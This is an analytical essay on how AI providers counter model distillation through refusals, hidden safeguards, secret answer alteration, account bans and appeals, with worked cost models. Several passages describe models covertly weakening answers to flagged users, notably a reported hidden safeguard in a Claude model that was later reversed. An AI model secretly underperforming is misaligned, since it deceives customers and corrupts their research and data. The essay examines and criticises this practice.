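When a model refuses before producing any output, the customer pays only for the input. The charge is therefore a weak deterrent to anyone sending short prompts, but it can be expensive for customers who submit long documents. A distiller whose prompts are as short as the physics problems, at 60 tokens each, would pay for 60 million tokens after a million refusals, while a legal team would pay for as many after only 4,000 refusals if it submitted court opinions of 15,000 tokens each. Anthropic could refund customers for refusals it later accepts were mistakes and still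 keep most of the deterrent.

### What the fall of 90 to 99 percent leaves out

Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract "10 to 100 times" fewer reasoning tokens, a fall of 90 to 99 percent. The claim does not cover ordinary answers.

The figure also depends on which distillers Anthropic knows about. Suppose extraction by those it has identified falls from 100 million tokens a week to 5 million, or by 95 percent. If others it hasn't noticed keep extracting 50 million a week, the total falls only from 150 million to 55 million, or by 63 percent.

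A fall in distillation on Anthropic's platform doesn't mean an equal fall elsewhere. 许 reports that Anthropic has urged other companies to build similar defences because distillers can otherwise move to a model with weaker protection. According to Radar Digital, the company also admits that it hasn't yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past all the new measures together, and that it doesn't know how long the results will last.

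OpenAI instead published a result from an internal test, in which the share of attempts that extracted protected reasoning fell from 54.0 percent on GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 percent on GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O’Shei. 新智元 says six AI models played the attackers. This kind of test allows a cleaner comparison between two models because the provider controls the attempts, but real distillers may try other methods. Neither company's figure counts the legitimate requests that failed because of the new measures, so neither is enough to judge whether the protection was worth the disruption to customers.

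### Weaker answers and the hidden safeguards of Claude Fable 5

A provider can pass a request to a weaker model instead of leaving it unanswered. Developers who use Claude can have the API do this automatically for some categories of request, though Anthropic recommends no replacement model for requests that try to extract reasoning. The response includes the name of the model that answered. For about an hour afterwards, the API may send further messages in the same conversation straight to that model.

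A customer-service app is usually better off with this arrangement. A benchmark team should turn it off, or at least record which model gave each answer. If a weaker model answers 300 of 12,000 questions, the team can use that record to exclude those 300.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, customers had no such record for some requests. The system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, said Fable would identify "requests targeting frontier LLM development" and limit its effectiveness without telling the user. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, published two days after the launch, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reported a "huge outcry" and Anthropic's reversal. The company apologised, told WIRED it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and promised that flagged requests would visibly go to the older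 Claude Opus 4.8.

These safeguards concerned help with building large language models, such as advice on training one. A request for help with a distillation program could have fallen within that category, but a physics problem whose answer later went into a training file would not have. Anthropic's statements about the reversal don't mention distillation, and its current documentation lists reasoning extraction separately from help with competing models. The June episode is therefore evidence about secret safeguards in general, but it doesn't show that Anthropic secretly altered answers to suspected distillers.

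Anthropic kept the safeguards hidden because a visible refusal lets a person change a request repeatedly and learn from each result where the limit lies. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. Anthropic said it could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives.

A hidden safeguard could do more damage than a visible one even if it affects fewer honest requests. Suppose the visible safeguard wrongly blocks 1,000 requests in a million and the hidden one wrongly weakens the answers to 100. The customer can reword or remove the 1,000 blocked requests, but the 100 weakened answers stay in the data. Customers affected by the hidden safeguard also don't know they have anything to report, so the provider can't use complaints to check whether its false positives are rare. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred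 Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

### Altering answers in secret

Three months after Anthropic's apology, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended secret alterations as one of three immediate actions against extraction. They advised AI companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that their campaigns yield less. This makes some sense, because a banned distiller knows at once that the provider has noticed and can open another account. A distiller who receives slightly worse answers may keep paying for weeks and then train a model on bad data.

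But the agencies also say that Chinese companies have sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. An ordinary insurer has no reason to run similar checks. The alteration could therefore fool only the honest customers whom the provider has flagged by mistake.

Suppose a model answers 80 percent of a benchmark's 12,000 questions correctly. The provider mistakes the run for extraction and alters a quarter of the answers, which lowers accuracy on those to 60 percent. The measured score is

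$$0.75 \times 80 + 0.25 \times 60 = 75 \text{ percent}$$

With 12,000 questions, chance alone would usually move the score by less than one point, so the team would be very confident in the wrong number it published. Running the benchmark five times wouldn't help if the provider altered the answers in every run. The published score would apply only to the altered service given to customers suspected of extraction, while ordinary customers would still get the model that scores 80 percent.

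Altered answers could distort a scientific study in a less obvious way. Suppose researchers ask a model 5,000 questions plainly and then ask them again with a request for reasons, and the model's true accuracy is 80 percent both times. If the provider suspects extraction and alters a fifth of the answers in the second group, and accuracy on those falls to 50 percent, the group's average falls to 74 percent. The researchers would conclude that asking for reasons makes the model less accurate, when the provider's changes caused the whole difference.

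Altered answers would put errors into whatever a business customer builds with them. If a bank uses a model to label 10 million documents and the provider secretly alters 0.1 percent of the labels, the bank will have 10,000 wrong labels and might never find out. If it did learn of the problem, it would have to recheck all 10 million documents. If the provider had refused those 10,000 requests instead, the bank would know which documents to label again.

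Some researchers have tried to alter only the reasoning, in the hope that honest users won't be affected. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues) changes the probabilities with which a model picks each next token, so that another model trained on its reasoning learns much less. The paper reports that the altered model stays useful. But a model can still give correct answers while its reasoning becomes harder to follow, which is a problem for a customer that pays for the reasoning, such as a textbook publisher buying worked solutions.

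If useful outputs are also easy to imitate, as Allouah and colleagues argue, it is hard to make outputs harder to copy without also making them less useful to customers. Altered reasoning could be less useful even when the final answer is right, so someone would have to test whether people learn as much from it, or find as many mistakes in it. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers. Such a test would be a good way to check whether it had succeeded.

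A provider that secretly alters answers should have at least as much evidence as it would need for a ban, and with that evidence it could ban the customer instead. The only advantage of altering answers over a ban is that it wastes the distiller's time and money. That might justify it for an account opened under a stolen identity, but never for a reseller's account, where hundreds of unsuspecting people could receive the same bad answers.

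### Suspensions and bans

新智元 reports that OpenAI bans whole networks of linked accounts at once, and that in some weeks of 2026 it closed tens of thousands of accounts. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic has closed tens of thousands in total, often less than two hours after a campaign began. Speed matters when a distiller sends millions of requests a day, but two hours is hardly enough time to get an answer from a customer. A provider acting this fast must therefore rely on evidence it already has, such as false names or stolen cards.

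Banning a network requires evidence about every account in it. Suppose a provider is 95 percent sure that one account is extracting, and 90 percent sure that each of 40 linked accounts has the same operator. If the links are the only evidence against those 40, each has a 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86 percent, chance of belonging to the distiller. This is below the 91 percent needed for a ban in the earlier example, and on average about six of the 40 would belong to someone else. The provider could ban the first account and suspend the others until their owners reply.

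A suspension stops the traffic as quickly as a ban and is easier to undo, provided the customer is told the reason and can still access its stored files. For the two-week-old account with 300,000 physics problems, it is enough for the provider to ask about the use and perhaps cap it temporarily. If the account shares a payment card and a problem list with 40 supposedly unrelated businesses, the provider has grounds to suspend all of them while it asks, and to ban any it finds registered under false names.

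## What a wrong ban costs and how it is put right

On Friday 17 April 2026, Anthropic cut off more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. Its technology chief, Patricio Molina, complained on X that Anthropic had given no warning and hadn't explained which rule Belo had broken. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* reports that employees lost their conversation histories and the connections between Claude and their other software. Belo got its access back after 15 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). Molina wrote that the ban was "apparently" a false positive.

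Later that month, employees of an agricultural technology company received emails on a Monday saying that Anthropic had suspended their accounts. One employee, alpinisme, wrote in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning* that there were about 70 users and that nobody at Anthropic had replied after a day and a half. The news site index.vn gives 110, but the lower figure is more credible because it comes from an employee.

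Nobody has reported that Anthropic suspected either company of distillation. Anthropic told Belo only that the accounts had violated its Usage Policy, which covers unauthorised training and many other misuses. But a company that Anthropic wrongly bans for distillation could lose the same tools and have to appeal in the same way.

### What the two companies lost

Neither company has published its losses. If each of Belo's 60 employees lost two hours of work at $40 an hour, the total would be $4,800, a manageable loss. A ban costs far more when a company has built Claude into something it sells. If a travel agency's booking assistant runs on the API, a 15-hour ban stops the assistant for all of the agency's customers, and some of them will book elsewhere.

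The agricultural company avoided this because its API keys kept working. But its administrators managed both the API account and the suspended team plan, and Anthropic had banned their email addresses, so they could no longer see the company's API usage or billing. A renewal bill still arrived the day after the suspension.

A customer accused of extraction needs its usage records to show what the traffic was for, and should replace its keys in case somebody has stolen one. If the suspension locks out its administrators, they may be unable to do either. A provider that suspends an organisation should therefore let at least one administrator view the records and cancel keys.

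alpinisme also objected to banning a whole organisation for what one person may have done, since a disgruntled employee or a careless intern could then cost everyone their access. Providers do have a reason to act against linked accounts together, because distillers spread their work over many of them. But this company's 70 accounts were openly part of one organisation. A provider could suspend the account that caused the alarm and ask the administrators about the rest.

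Anthropic told Belo that its staff had reviewed the automated signals before revoking access. If the ban was a mistake, that human review failed to catch it. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* is an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and doesn't represent the OECD's official view. It treats the restored access as confirmation that the automated system malfunctioned. Restored access doesn't establish that, because a provider may also restore an organisation's access after finding that only one employee broke a rule.

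### The appeal, step by step

A banned user receives an email with a link to an appeal form, and has to log in to claude.ai with the banned account to open it. Anthropic's Safeguards team can then investigate and either restore the account or leave the ban in place. On its help page, Anthropic sets no deadline and warns that replies currently take longer than normal. In the meantime, banned users can export their data themselves, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation.

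The procedure is slightly different if Anthropic has put an organisation on hold but considers the user's own account in good standing. After logging in, the user sees the organisation's name and a "Request a review" button. This distinction would have helped the agricultural company, where alpinisme first mistook the email for a personal ban and tried to remember what could have caused it.

Anthropic also warns customers, who can contest a warning by email but not through the form. Warnings to API customers depend on how much rule-breaking Anthropic detects across the whole account, so one careless team at a company, or a few abusive users of an app, can lead to a warning that covers everybody's traffic.

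The weakest part of the procedure is the provider's initial explanation. alpinisme wondered whether conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites had caused the suspension. In an extraction case, a customer with 40 projects would have to guess which one looked suspicious, or explain all of them. If the provider named the dates and the prompt template, the customer could pass the question to the right engineer within an hour.

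The lack of a named contact is nearly as bad. Molina complained publicly that a Google Form was the only way to appeal, and joked after regaining access that "Twitter is a service". Tom's Hardware points out that nobody knows whether the bad publicity caused the reversal. The agricultural company messaged an Anthropic employee who had replied in Molina's thread, but got no answer. Two cases are too few to show that public complaints work better than the form, but if such complaints do work better, the system favours customers with a large following.

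A provider that reverses a ban should restore the customer's access. If it told other AI companies that the customer was a suspected distiller, it also needs to tell them it was wrong, or the customer may run into trouble with its next supplier. The provider should then search for other accounts it banned because of the same signal. If a wrongly flagged template caused one ban, other customers who use that template may be waiting for a reply to their own appeals, or may have given up.

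### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each six-month period. The counts below come from *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and its January 2026 and July 2026 versions. The last two columns are calculated from these counts.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per 100 appeals | Reversals per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
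| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 | 3.7 |

Between the last two periods, bans increased almost eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. These counts don't show whether Anthropic made more mistakes or became better at correcting them.

The rate of 3.7 reversals per 1,000 bans, or 0.37 percent, is closer to the share of bans that were mistakes than to a false positive rate, which is the share of legitimate accounts that are banned. It probably underestimates the share of mistaken bans, because some wrongly banned people never appeal and Anthropic presumably rejects some appeals it should accept.

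Suppose Anthropic had 100 million legitimate accounts in the first half of 2026. If everyone it wrongly banned had appealed and won, there would have been 42,000 wrong bans, a false positive rate of 0.042 percent. If only one in five had appealed and won, there would have been 210,000 wrong bans and a rate of 0.21 percent. The published counts would be identical in both cases. (The 100 million is invented, and a different total would change both rates.)

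Anthropic may also have reversed some bans out of leniency towards people who did break a rule, and a ban reversed in July can date from June. The ratio of reversals to bans can also mislead. If most of the 11.4 million banned accounts belonged to people who register in bulk with false details, few of them would appeal, and the ratio would be low however badly Anthropic treated ordinary customers.

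For extraction, the totals are even less informative. 许 reports that Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, which is less than 1 percent of 11.4 million. The 42,000 reversals could include thousands of those accounts or none of them. A separate count of distillation bans, appeals and reversals would be much more useful, especially if Anthropic counted organisations as well as accounts, since Belo's lockout was one decision that affected more than 60 accounts.

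### What contracts and the law promise

According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, the policy allows Anthropic to slow down, suspend or permanently close a business customer's account without prior notice. Users of an app built on Claude can also lose access if its developer breaks the rules. Anthropic offers a review through its appeal form, but the review has no deadline, so it is of little use to a company whose product has stopped working.

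Anthropic's contract also limits what a wrongly banned customer can recover. It excludes lost profits and caps liability at 12 months of fees, both for claims against Anthropic and for claims by it. Suppose a company pays Anthropic $100,000 a year and loses $1 million in sales because of a wrong ban. The company could recover at most $100,000, and possibly nothing, since lost sales are mostly lost profits. It would first have to prove a breach, which is difficult when the contract lets Anthropic act on a reasonable belief.

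The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that store users' content to give reasons when they close an account over that content, and requires online platforms to offer a complaint procedure. But Anthropic reports under it only for "certain features of Claude.ai", so an API customer can't safely rely on the Act.

The EU's 2019 platform-to-business regulation has rules that fit the problem better, but it probably doesn't cover API customers. It requires a platform to give a statement of reasons when it suspends a business and, with some exceptions, 30 days' notice before it ends the service completely. These rules protect businesses that use a platform to reach consumers, such as hotels on a booking site, whereas a company that buys answers through an API is an ordinary purchaser. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation.

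The General Data Protection Regulation limits important decisions made entirely by software, but it protects individuals, so a company can't invoke it on its own behalf. The United States has no general law that requires a software supplier to explain a ban to a business customer. For most companies, then, the realistic protection is a negotiated contract that names a contact, sets a deadline for review, and requires the provider to give reasons for a ban. A customer that commits to a minimum payment should also settle in advance whether it still owes the money during a ban.

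Large customers are most likely to get such terms. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been trying to move companies to multi-year contracts with fixed minimum payments in return for cheaper tokens. Customers negotiating these contracts can ask for concessions in return, an opportunity that customers who accept the standard terms and pay by credit card don't have.

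### Large customers and paying distillers

Anthropic has strong reasons to avoid wrongly banning its biggest customers. In October 2026 it filed an S-1, the document a company submits to US regulators before selling shares to the public. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that two unnamed customers each brought in 12 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer accounted for more than 10 percent of revenue, but the top five still made up about a quarter.

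Kahn puts Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 at $16.28 billion. If its top five customers paid a quarter of that too, they averaged about $814 million each over the six months, or $187,000 an hour. Banning one of them for 15 hours, as happened to Belo, would then cost Anthropic about $2.8 million in fees. The bigger danger is that the customer leaves, since many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or quit with little or no notice.

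Nearly half of Anthropic's sales come through Amazon and Google, which supply much of its computing power. Mistakenly banning one of their clients could therefore annoy Amazon or Google as well as the client.

A distiller is also a paying customer. About 80 percent of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from companies that pay by usage, so a distiller who collects more answers pays more. Kahn puts Anthropic's cost of serving tokens to customers at $2.4 billion for the same period, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. At that average, Anthropic loses about 85 cents, after serving costs, for each dollar of a distiller's business it refuses.

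How much Anthropic actually loses by refusing a distiller depends on how busy its computers are. Anthropic pays for much of its computing power whether or not customers use it, so if machines would otherwise stand idle, almost all of the distiller's payment is gain. If the machines are full, another customer can take the distiller's place and Anthropic loses very little.

Anthropic says it has given up "meaningful revenue" by refusing distillers' traffic, which 许 reports amounted to trillions of tokens. The company acknowledged that defences are expensive and that doing nothing would be easier. That is a fair description of the incentive, but Anthropic doesn't say how much money was at stake. If the traffic came to five trillion tokens, and assuming an average price of $10 per million, it would have brought in $50 million, or 0.3 percent of the first half's revenue.

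The filing also gives a larger figure for enforcement in general. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that customers whose use broke Anthropic's rules accounted for an estimated 5 to 7 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Even 5 percent is more than $800 million, since the first half alone brought in $16.28 billion. Anthropic told investors that tighter restrictions on these customers could slow its growth.

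That estimate covers customers who broke rules of any kind, so it does not measure revenue from distillation alone. It does suggest that Anthropic has a financial reason to be lenient, but Anthropic also has a reason to be strict, because it competes with the companies that distil Claude. Which reason matters more probably depends on the customer. A reseller that brings in $200 million a year and may be passing on some distillers' requests is harder to ban than a rival laboratory that pays little.

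### When a ban is worth the risk

The earlier rule for choosing a response also works in dollars. Let $C$ be the cost of a wrong ban, $L$ the loss from letting extraction continue and $p$ the probability of extraction. On average, a ban costs $(1-p)C$ and leaving the account open costs $pL$, so a ban is the cheaper choice when

$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

Suppose a wrong ban costs $2 million. That could be $1.5 million in profit from a customer that leaves for good, and $500,000 from others that leave after reading about it. If continued extraction would cost $500,000, the provider should ban only when it is more than 80 percent sure:

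$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{2{,}000{,}000 + 500{,}000} = 0.80$$

$L$ is much harder to estimate than $C$, because it depends on what a rival can do with the answers, and people disagree about how much distillation helps. With $L$ at $5 million, the threshold falls to 29 percent. Some of the loss may also fall on the public. Anthropic says the Chinese developer Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models, and if a resulting model helped criminals break into a hospital, the hospital would bear the loss.

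$L$ should include only the loss that a ban would prevent. If half of distillers continue under a new name the next day, banning a distiller prevents an average of $250,000 of the $500,000 loss, and the threshold rises to 89 percent.

The provider can also pay for a review before deciding. Suppose a review cost $5,000 and always reached the right answer. It would be better than leaving the account open whenever $p$ was above 1 percent, and better than an immediate ban whenever $p$ was below 99.75 percent, so hardly any customer would be worth banning without one.

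Real reviews make mistakes. Suppose this one recognises 90 percent of distillers but wrongly condemns 5 percent of honest customers, and the provider follows its result. The average cost is then

$$5{,}000 + 0.10\,p\,L + 0.05\,(1-p)\,C$$

where the second term is for distillers it misses and the third for honest customers it condemns.

| Probability of extraction | Leave open | Ban at once | Review first | Cheapest choice |
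|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50,000 | $1,800,000 | $100,000 | Leave open |
| 50% | $250,000 | $1,000,000 | $80,000 | Review first |
| 90% | $450,000 | $200,000 | $60,000 | Review first |
| 99% | $495,000 | $20,000 | $55,500 | Ban at once |

A review is now the cheapest choice when the provider is between about 19 and 97 percent sure of extraction. At 90 percent, the provider would ban under the original rule, but a review saves it $140,000 on average. At 10 percent, a review isn't worthwhile, mainly because it would wrongly find some honest customers guilty, and only slightly because of the $5,000 fee.

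A more careful review could therefore be worth a higher cost. If it cost $20,000 but wrongly ruled against only 1 percent of honest customers, it would be worth ordering at about 9 percent or above. The money might pay for a second analyst to read the customer's answers, or for the few extra days an honest company needs to find its logs.

A longer review can be expensive if the suspicion is right. If a distiller does $500,000 of damage evenly over ten days, a two-day review allows another $100,000 of damage. A temporary usage cap would reduce that loss without closing the account.

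### Why small customers are cheaper to ban

$C$ is far lower for a small customer if the provider counts only its own losses. Suppose the provider would lose $20,000 by wrongly banning a two-person start-up, and $L$ is still $500,000. The threshold is then just under 4 percent. If the provider banned start-ups with a 4 percent chance of being distillers, 24 out of every 25 banned would be innocent. It would have to be 99 percent sure before banning a customer worth $50 million.

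The option of a review helps the start-up less than it helps the customer in the earlier example. With the $5,000 review from the table, the provider would still save money by banning the start-up immediately if the probability that it is extracting the model is above about 20 percent. The earlier customer would get a review at any probability up to 97 percent. The provider might therefore ban a group of start-ups without a review even though nearly four out of five were honest.

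Large customers can also do more damage, because they can collect more answers. If the $50 million customer could cause a loss of $12.5 million, its threshold would be 80 percent, the same as in the first example. For a start-up that can afford only a few thousand requests, $L$ should be much lower than $500,000. Estimating $L$ for each customer therefore removes some of the inequality. If the provider uses one figure for everybody, it treats small customers as though they could do as much harm as large ones.

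The better correction is to include the customer's losses in $C$. Suppose the ban would cost the start-up $300,000 because its product stops working just as it tries to win its first clients. The total cost of a wrong ban is then $320,000, and the threshold rises from 4 to 39 percent. With the $5,000 review available, an immediate ban would make sense only above about 84 percent.

A company that answers only to its shareholders has little reason to consider a $300,000 loss that falls on someone else. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) acknowledges a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against those of people "materially affected" by its conduct. Those people surely include the owners of a start-up that Anthropic has wrongly shut down. Under Delaware law, customers can't sue to enforce this duty, so its effect depends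 on what Anthropic's directors choose to do.

A provider could check for unequal treatment by comparing how often small and large customers win their appeals. If small customers win far more often, the provider is probably banning them on weaker evidence. The comparison misses small customers who never appeal, so the provider should also review a random sample of uncontested bans.
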